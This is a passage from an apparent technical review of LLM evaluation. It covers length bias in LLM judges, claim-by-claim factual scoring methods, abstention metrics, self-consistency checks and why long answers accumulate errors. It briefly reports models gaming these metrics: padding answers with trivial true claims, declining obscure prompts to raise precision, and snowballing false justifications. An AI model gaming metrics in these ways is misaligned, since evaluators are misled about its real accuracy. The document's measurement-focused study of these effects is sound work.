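| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

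All five judges could usually recognise a complete answer, but they treated filler very differently. A summary early in the paper contradicts these results by giving a negative bias for every judge. Claude's −0.12 amounts to a net six verdicts out of 50, so its apparent preference for brevity may be due to chance. Llama's score amounts to a net 22, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The filler was machine-written, and 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the originals. Soumik scored those pairs by their actual lengths, but they provide little evidence about padding.

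A fixed correction, such as deducting the same amount for every extra hundred words, can't suit all these judges. A deduction large enough for Llama would make Claude favour short answers, and one that suited Claude would leave most of Llama's bias in place. The bias also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o went from roughly neutral to +0.28 under the combined prompt, which also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers, from 58.0% to 69.5%. A change can therefore bring a judge closer to human preferences overall while making it favour filler more.

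Dubois and colleagues' regression is more flexible because it estimates φ from the judge's verdicts. Evaluators who change the judge or its prompt need to estimate φ again.

Other tests of judges give mixed results. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs of long answers, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose the longer answer while people preferred the concise one. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges of combined text and images strongly favour a wordier answer with the same meaning. However, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges using one fixed comparison prompt. An evaluator can check a particular judge for length bias by running it on padded and truncated answers to their own questions, with the prompt they intend to use.

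Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so a preference for formatting can be mistaken for a preference for length. When Soumik gave the judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, four of the five favoured Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time. Removing the formatting before judging avoids this confusion.

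### Human readers

Agreement with people is a sensible test of an LLM judge only if length doesn't mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the experiment on length, 179 people rated answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of confidence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

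People trusted the models' answers more when the explanations were long than when they were short, even though the answers were already fixed and a longer explanation couldn't make them more accurate. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length affected trust as if it didn't.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a participant would rate a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. That probability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, and experts might make better use of a long explanation.

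A small experiment suggests that the relation between length and error detection may not be simple. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 reasoning problems with explanations by GPT-5 and asked whether each response was correct. The researchers had planted an error in the conclusion of seven responses. They sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

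When a response was wrong, the estimated chance that a participant would notice was 25% for short responses (95% interval 13–42%), 54% for medium ones (36–71%) and 31% for long ones (17–49%). These intervals are wide. When a response was right, participants judged it correctly 72% to 81% of the time, with little difference by length.

These figures are too uncertain to support a recommended length. The seven wrong responses were split among three groups, so each group had only a few, and the errors in the medium group may have been easier to spot. Friedman and colleagues also did not vary length independently of the problem. Every error was a conclusion that contradicted sound reasoning, a clue readers don't have when the error is a false date in the middle of a paragraph.

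Leaderboards built on human votes have begun to correct for length as well. LMSYS (2024), which runs Chatbot Arena, added response length and counts of Markdown headings, bold text and lists to its Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar adjustment for length, Markdown and loading time. These corrections can remove credit for useful content, because length and formatting may be part of what made an answer good. They also cannot detect errors that the voters missed, so it is still necessary to check the claims in an answer.

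## Measuring factual accuracy and consistency in long answers

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very useful. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of real people mixed true and false claims. Their method, also called FActScore, checks an answer claim by claim, and most later methods follow similar steps.

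Suppose the long answer about Einstein ends: "Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity. He died in Princeton in 1955." The check would go as follows:

1. Split the text into atomic claims. A language model usually does this. Here it might produce four: Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, he received it for the theory of relativity, he died in Princeton, and he died in 1955.
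2. Make each claim self-contained. "He died in Princeton" becomes "Albert Einstein died in Princeton", because nobody can look up "he".
3. Find evidence, for example Einstein's Wikipedia page.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The page gives a different reason for the prize, so that claim fails and the other three pass.
5. Compute factual precision. Three of the four claims have support, so it is 75%.

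A model's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. A model can therefore raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of all requests, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5%. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims per answer alongside the score. For instance, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

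People first did the checking, which cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated it with a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model that judges each claim against them. The automated scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but only because the researchers chose the best version of the checker for each model. The version that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity, an assistant with web search.

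A checker's average score can also be close to correct even when some of its verdicts are wrong, because the errors cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than the small open model LLaMA, but it tended to overestimate precision because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

### Where the evidence comes from

FActScore relies on a single Wikipedia page, which may omit facts found elsewhere. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counts this claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't confirm it, although the film's page does.

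SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model makes each claim self-contained and discards claims it classifies as irrelevant. It then sends five search queries for each remaining claim and rates the claim using the returned snippets.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google Search, but it sends the claim itself as the only query and reads up to ten results. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. The extraction model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns without a separate step.

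Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, first checks claims against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, a model rewrites the claim to make sense on its own and runs one Google search.

| Method | Evidence | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | $0.02 | 0.67 | 69.97% |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | $0.49 | 28.70 | 84.48% |
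| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | $0.07 | 7.17 | 89.31% |
| VeriScore | One Google search per claim | About $2.60 | Not in this test | Not in this test |

The figures for FActScore, SAFE and BAFE come from Zhao and colleagues' test on 786 claims, taken from 18 biographies written by three models. Three students looked up every claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct. VeriScore's cost comes from Song and colleagues, who spent $1,038 checking 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models. The answers and prices differed, so the costs aren't directly comparable.

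Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the work more cheaply. The best of these at judging claims had an F1 score of 0.841 against human labels, which is a different measure from the percentages in the table. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor, but VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

FActScore's 69.97% and its error of less than two points in the original study come from tests that measured different things. Min and colleagues compared average scores, using annotators who could consult only Wikipedia, while Zhao and colleagues compared individual claims, using annotators who could consult the whole internet. Zhao and colleagues' test also favours a method that starts with Wikipedia, because its subjects were drawn from people who have Wikipedia pages. BAFE's lead may be smaller on other topics, such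 as tax law.

More searching did not always help. The test included the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's five searches kept returning a snippet that listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to the words "Academy Awards", and SAFE rejected the claim. BAFE's single search also returned the film's Wikipedia entry, which gave the correct number.

BAFE still disagreed with people on about one claim in nine. If 95 of 100 claims are true, and a checker wrongly rejects eight of the true ones and wrongly accepts two false ones, the measured precision is 89% instead of 95%. A larger sample won't correct this error if the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes on every answer. A gap of two or three points between versions of a model could therefore come from the checker, especially if the new version writes in a style that the checker handles differently.

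Thin evidence causes much larger scoring errors outside biographies. Song and colleagues asked people to judge 320 claims on a range of subjects using only Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. For example, no result confirmed or contradicted one model's claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so the precision it reports can be far below the share of claims that are true.

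*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports a factual precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini on Min and colleagues' 183 biography prompts. GPT-4o scored above 90% on the same prompts when Zhao and colleagues checked it with BAFE. GPT-4o is the stronger model, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 75 points. Much of the gap probably comes from the evidence Jafari and colleagues retrieved, which neither supported nor contradicted most claims.

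Evidence can also be out of date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers that accepted old search results for claims about changing facts. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model should save the retrieved evidence, or check both versions at the same time, so that a change in the search results isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

### How splitting changes the score

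The same two sentences about Einstein's prize and death can get different precision scores depending on how the splitter divides them into claims. With four claims, precision was 75%. If the splitter keeps "died in Princeton in 1955" as one claim, two of three pass and precision is 67%. If it divides the prize into three claims (that he won a Nobel Prize, that it was in physics, and that it was the 1921 prize), five of six pass and precision is 83%.

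*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that FActScore depends on how an answer is split into claims, and warns that a higher score doesn't imply a better split. Anyone comparing models should therefore use the same splitter and prompt for all of them.

Splitting can also introduce errors. "Received the 1921 Nobel Prize" might become "received the Nobel Prize in 1921", which is false because Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which would remove this one.

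Leaving a claim unsplit can cause the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that checkers sometimes accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them. If the sentence about the prize isn't split, a checker could accept it because Einstein did win the prize, even though the sentence gives the wrong reason.

Self-contained claims can be harder to keep small. *DnDScore* (2024) found that claims rewritten to stand alone tend to absorb information from neighbouring claims. For example, "He died in Princeton" might become "Albert Einstein, who won the Nobel Prize for relativity, died in Princeton". The error about the prize would then make both this claim and the one about the prize fail, so one mistake would count twice.

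Recent hand checks suggest that outright errors in splitting answers into claims are uncommon. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking veterinary answers, reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 inspected passages. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.07 in the affected passages, or 0.006 across all 120. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. Both groups were checking their own systems, but limited evidence looks like the bigger problem.

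Splitters also differ in how they handle statements that nobody can verify. FActScore and SAFE are designed to extract everything. If the Einstein answer ended with "His curiosity still inspires us all", the extra claim would probably be marked unsupported, and the paragraph's precision would fall from 75% to 60%. VeriScore would leave that sentence out. When three people compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

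After splitting an answer into claims, FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and BAFE weight every claim equally, so a wrong dose of medicine lowers precision as much as a wrong middle name. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists equal weighting among the method's basic assumptions, along with the assumptions that sources never conflict and that whether they support a claim is never debatable.

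### Padding with trivial claims

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. Suppose the paragraph about Einstein also included six claims such as "Einstein was a person" and "Einstein was a scientist". Nine of its ten claims would then be true, and precision would rise from 75% to 90%, even though the paragraph would still give the false reason for the prize.

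Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to write repetitive or obvious statements can exceed 80% precision while conveying almost nothing. Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before the checker sees them. It removes claims that another claim already implies, and weights the rest by how surprising they are:

weight = −log P(claim | trivial facts about the subject)

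The trivial facts for a biography might be that the subject exists and is a person. A claim that these facts make certain has a probability of 1 and a weight of 0. A specific date of birth has a low probability and a high weight. CORE then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another.

Filtering makes little difference in ordinary answers. *DnDScore* applied CORE to model-written biographies, and most scores moved by less than two percentage points, with the largest change a fall of almost four. Padding is a greater danger when developers use factual precision as a training reward, because training can then push the model towards safe, empty statements.

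CORE's basic weighting gives credit for claims that are informative but irrelevant. For example, if a question asks for Einstein's date of birth, an answer still gets credit for mentioning his move to Munich, because that claim is specific and true. Jiang and colleagues allow for a relevance test that would give such claims a weight of zero.

### Adding recall with F1@K

Because precision alone rewards writing less, F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted, combines it with an estimate of recall. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

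P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain. Recall rises until the answer has K supported claims, and further supported claims don't increase it.

Suppose a short answer has 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and a long answer has 80, 68 of them supported. The short answer's precision is 0.95 and the long answer's is 0.85.

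| | Short answer (19 of 20) | Long answer (68 of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, K = 64 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| F1@K, K = 64 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Recall, K = 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1@K, K = 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The long answer scores far higher when K is 64, but the short one scores higher when K is 20. The order reverses between K = 21 and K = 22, so changing K by one can decide which answer looks better. The long answer also contains 12 unsupported claims, compared with one in the short answer, and this difference may matter more to the reader than either score.

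Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims produced by all the tested models for each type of prompt. It ranged from 11 for everyday conversations with ChatGPT to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. K therefore depends on which models are tested, and adding several wordy ones raises it, which lowers the scores of terse models whose answers haven't changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and can penalise short answers that are sufficient.

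A change in answer length can look like factual drift between model versions. In Song and colleagues' results, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average combined score of 56.0, and the November version averaged 43.5. They attribute the lower score to shorter answers, which averaged 8.6 sentences compared with 16.0 for the June version. Someone who saw only the combined scores might conclude that the newer model knew less. Reporting S, N and K separately would prevent this mistake.

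It is better to base K on what the question requires. For a task in which the answer must include a supplied list of claims, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the length of the list. For open questions, Jafari and colleagues build the list by retrieving outside documents about the subject, extracting their facts and merging duplicates. An LLM judge rates each fact for relevance to the question and importance to the subject, then decides whether the answer includes it. Recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers, with or without extra weight for the important ones.

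They also divide the number of claims in an answer by the number of facts on the list, which gives a rough measure of wordiness. On LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per listed fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini's extra claims added little coverage, with recall of 44.4% against GPT-4o mini's 42.6%, and its precision was ten points lower, at 28.6% against 38.6%. But the thin evidence that lowers the precision figures also limits the list, because a fact missing from the retrieved documents can't count towards recall.

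### Short questions and the option to abstain

Questions with one short answer take much less work to grade than long texts, and they make abstentions easy to count. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its main measures are the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two. A model with 40 correct answers, 20 incorrect ones and 40 abstentions scores 40% and 67%, with a harmonic mean of 50%.

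Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers in each group, the measures are:

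accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate here is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gives 40 correct answers, gives 20 wrong ones and abstains 40 times, its accuracy is 40%, its hallucination rate is 33% (20 out of 60), and its index is 20.

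Accuracy and hallucination rate can rise together. Suppose an update makes this model guess on 30 of the questions where it used to abstain, and five of those guesses are right. It now has 45 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and ten abstentions. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 45%, but the hallucination rate has risen to 82% and the index has fallen to 0. Whether this counts as factual drift between versions depends on the measure, so an evaluator should publish all three counts.

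Jackson and colleagues found differences of this kind between real models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both had 39% accuracy, but the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5 gave about 49.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never abstained when it didn't know, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong. The index has a different weakness. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

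These tests also leave out long answers, where drift within an answer occurs. A model may give a correct date when asked for it alone and a wrong one in the tenth sentence of a biography, so a good score on short questions doesn't replace checking each claim in a long answer.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When a model summarises a report or answers from a company's files, evaluators can check its answer against the source document. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, gives a model a long document and a request, and LLM judges decide whether the document supports the whole answer. The judges also reject answers that don't properly address the request, because otherwise a model could score well by copying one sentence from the document.

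The software company Vectara has models summarise documents and publishes the results on a leaderboard. A trained classifier checks each summary against its source, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it labels inconsistent. The leaderboard also lists how often each model produced a summary and how long the summaries were.

Length matters because one unsupported detail can fail a whole answer. Suppose each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported. A summary with five claims would then fail 4.9% of the time, and one with 20 claims would fail 18.2% of the time. The longer summaries would look much less faithful, but checking each claim separately would show the same error rate per claim.

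Both tests measure faithfulness, so a model can lose marks for adding correct background from its training. A worse score therefore doesn't establish factual drift.

### Agreement across repeated answers

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common ways to measure agreement between a model's own answers without a reference.

SelfCheckGPT suits long answers because it scores each sentence. The model first writes a main answer without random sampling, then several more with it. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main answer with the other answers, for example by prompting a language model to judge whether they support it. A sentence that the other answers contradict gets a high score, meaning it is more likely to be false.

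Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. A program groups answers that imply each other, so "14 March 1879" and "March 14th, 1879" fall into the same group. It then calculates:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability that an answer falls in a given group, which can be estimated from the share of answers in that group. If every answer has the same meaning, the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which form three equal groups with an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

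Grouping by meaning prevents differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty. But as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, high entropy doesn't show why a model is uncertain, and both methods miss errors that the model repeats every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this problem is. They asked open models general-knowledge and science questions, and for each question generated one answer without random variation and 15 with it. They called it a self-consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

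They then tested whether semantic entropy could separate wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A wrong answer that the model always repeats has almost no entropy, while a right answer may still vary a little, so the method can rate the wrong one as less risky.

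Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. As model size increased within the Qwen and Llama families, these errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common, while errors that varied between samples became much less common. If a new version of a model gives more consistent answers across samples, it may have become more accurate or more consistent in its mistakes.

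A different model can catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed one model's answers to a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.83 for a classifier using Qwen's own activity and 0.87 for one using Llama 3.1 70B's.

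That method requires access to the checking model's internals. A simpler option is to ask a model from another developer the same questions and look up the claims on which the two models disagree. Models can share a misconception, so the evaluator should also look up a sample of the claims on which they agree.

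## Whether longer answers cause more errors

A long answer usually contains more false claims than a short one because it contains more claims, even if every claim is equally likely to be true. Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, falls only if claims become less likely to be true as the answer grows. In that case, cutting the extra claims makes the remaining answer more accurate on average. If precision is steady, cutting claims removes true and false ones in equal proportion.

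Suppose a model makes 12 claims per 100 words, a number invented for illustration. At 94.5% precision, a 100-word answer has 0.66 false claims on average and a 500-word answer has 3.3. If precision drops to 90.5% in the 500-word answer, that answer has 5.7. Just over half of the increase from 0.66 to 5.7 then comes from the additional claims, and the rest from lower precision. Zhao and colleagues measured these two levels of precision in biographies written by GPT-4o.

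A count of errors can't show whether longer answers have a higher error rate or just more text in which to make errors. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions in long machine-written stories increased roughly linearly with length, which is what a constant error rate would produce. Raw counts would also favor GPT-4o over Claude Sonnet 4.5, because all of GPT-4o's stories were under 3,000 words, while about 91% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were over 6,000.

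*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tended to be longer but, as with verbosity compensation, hard questions could explain both the errors and the length. To show whether length causes errors, a test has to change the length of the answer and keep the question the same, rather than compare the long and short answers that a model happens to write.

### Asking for more words on the same subject

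Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-4o. They asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, and changed only the requested length, which was roughly 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model always chose its most probable next token. BAFE checked the claims.

Precision for biographies was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These drops are 4 percentage points or less, but the share of false claims rose by more than 60% in both cases, from 5.5% to 9.5% for biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects. More than half of the fall for biographies came between 100 and 200 words, so the decline isn't confined to very long answers.

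This is good evidence that asking GPT-4o for more words lowers its measured precision. Some of the drop could still be due to checker error, if longer answers contain more true details that are too obscure for BAFE to find evidence for.

The method also depends on models writing roughly the length they are asked for. *LongWeave* (2025) found that most models missed their targets, especially at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and that GPT-4o consistently wrote far less than requested. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore may not apply to answers of several thousand words.

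### Three explanations for the fall

Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three possible causes.

One is error propagation, in which a false claim makes later ones more likely because the model continues from its own text. They turned each biography into a series of 0s for supported claims and 1s for unsupported ones, then calculated the autocorrelation:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

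Here xₜ is the value for claim t, x̄ is the average for that biography, and k is the lag, or how many places apart the two claims are. If rₖ is 0, an error does not help predict whether the claim k places later is also wrong. The average rₖ was about 0.1 at a lag of one and close to zero at longer lags.

Because errors were rare, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims means that the risk of error roughly doubles for one claim after a false one, then returns to normal. If 9% of claims are false, a claim is false about 18% of the time after a false one and 8% of the time after a true one. This increase may not mean that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and concern the same obscure event.

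The researchers also planted errors by writing a false version of each biography's first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o then continued from each version. The table gives the precision of each part.

| Opening sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
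| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The second sentence was half a point less accurate, but the continuation as a whole was slightly more accurate. It also contained slightly fewer claims (58.6 against 60.4), which may explain the gain. But a wrong date of birth is unlikely to cause later errors, since almost nothing in an actor's career follows from it, so this test is much weaker evidence about a false premise that later sentences rely on.

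Longer answers may also be less accurate because of long context, since the model has more of its own text to take into account. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote sections of varying length on people's early lives, each followed by 200 words on the person's career. At these lengths, the amount of earlier text made no real difference. Precision in the career section was 92.50% after about 100 words of early life and 92.26% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450.

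The last explanation is facts exhaustion, in which a model would use its most reliable facts first and then have to fill the remaining space with less reliable ones. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two. They pooled answers so that both conditions covered the same topics with the same number of words on each. For early life and career, precision was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.49% and 85.35%. Precision was higher with two topics per answer for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

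Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. Their experiments support it better than the other two explanations, but the test is indirect. It shows that GPT-4o is less accurate when it writes 400 words about someone's childhood than when it writes 200. It doesn't measure what GPT-4o has learned or whether the model uses its most reliable facts first. The lower accuracy could also partly reflect a lack of evidence about minor details.

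One of the paper's examples fits this explanation poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh began in February 2010. The 200-word version put the appointment in 2009, which the paper marks as an error. The model hadn't run out of facts, because the shorter version also dated the start of his term.

ul Islam and colleagues offer another explanation. In their test, the prompt fixed the order of the five facts, so the models couldn't choose to start with the ones they knew best, and accuracy still fell from the first to the fifth. They suggest that answering several requests together makes it harder to retrieve each fact. That would not be exhaustion, although the same pattern could appear if the prompts tended to ask for easier facts first.

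### When an early error does spread

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that errors propagate much more strongly. They call it "snowballing" when a model commits to a wrong answer and then justifies it with a claim that it can recognise as false when asked separately.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning. Average accuracy was 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

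For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. Asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly answered no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications in this way, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The right reply to most of these checks was "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" may have raised both figures. Even so, the initial wrong answer probably led to the false factorisation, since a model is unlikely to factorise a number it has just called prime.

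Length did not cause these errors. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models wrote more, but their accuracy improved greatly because they wrote their working before the answer. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions.

Errors can also snowball when a model works step by step before answering. In one case ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, and its next step relied on the invented flight. When GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, its response contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. These are 2023 models, and many current ones reason before they answer, so the error rates are of historical interest. Snowballing is still worth testing for in any assistant that answers before explaining.

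### Where accuracy falls, and what stopping there costs

Spataru and colleagues measured the order of true and false claims without trying to establish what caused it. Their semantic drift score looks for the position k that best divides an answer into a mostly true part and a mostly false part:

score = maximum over k of ½ × (share of claims before k that are true + share of claims after k that are false)

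Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which the first six are true and three of the last four are false. Dividing it after the sixth claim gives a score of ½ × (1 + 0.75), or 0.875. An answer would score 1 if every true claim came before every false one. The drift point is the dividing position that gives the highest score.

Biographies by LLaMa2-70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78, although a larger share of GPT-4's claims were true. The paper gives about 0.5 as the score for an answer with no clear order, but even a random order scores higher because the score is taken at the best of many positions. It is fairer to compare each biography with shuffled versions of its claims. By that test, the separation was statistically significant in more than 40% of LLaMa2-70B's biographies, so in many of the others the order could be due to chance.

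The drift point often came early, falling within the first tenth of the claims in 37% of the biographies. Longer paragraphs didn't have higher drift scores, so a high score doesn't simply mean that an answer was too long.

Spataru and colleagues then used several rules to cut the text short. One ended the text when the end token was among the model's most probable next tokens. Another ended it when the sentences started to become less consistent with other biographies the model had written of the same person.

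| Stopping rule | Claims per biography | Precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit (no early stopping) | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| End token in the top five | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| End token in the top ten | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Falling agreement between samples | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| Drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

The last rule can't be used in practice, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are true. Even with that knowledge, the rule removed 58% of the true claims along with 92% of the false ones. A looser setting of the agreement rule kept 58.4% of the true claims, at 64.8% precision.

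Early stopping would work whether the later errors came from earlier ones or from a lack of reliable facts, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Whether models recognise their own false claims

If a model can tell that its later claims are false, a lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for them. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, tested this on biographies. They turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer, and asked the model that had written it to choose "true", "false" or "none of the above". This gave two measures:

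- Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
- Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

The models included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Precision was generally highest at the beginning of the biographies, but Self-Known and Self-Unknown changed little throughout. For two Mistral models, precision also stayed nearly level, although the later parts contained many more unsupported claims. The number of errors can therefore rise without a fall in precision.

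The scores are hard to interpret as measures of knowledge. Even the strongest models averaged only about 50% on Self-Known, failing to confirm about half of their own true claims. The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the test. When ChatGPT could answer only "true" or "false", it accepted many true claims that it no longer accepted once "none of the above" was an option.

Tu and colleagues also derive a formula that links the two measures to precision:

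precision = (1 − Self-Unknown) / (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known)

The formula assumes that the share of claims a model accepts equals the share that are true. Its estimates closely matched human labels for ChatGPT, but it can give absurd results. For example, it would predict a precision of 0 for a model that caught all of its false claims and wrongly rejected a few true ones. The formula is therefore not a substitute for checking the claims.

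Finally, Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant passages from Wikipedia. The biographies then had far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end. The researchers think error propagation is the likely reason, but they did not alter an early error to see whether later claims changed. In a long biography, the model could also run out of facts from the passages, just as it could run out of facts it knows.

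### Newer models, and why the findings on propagation differ

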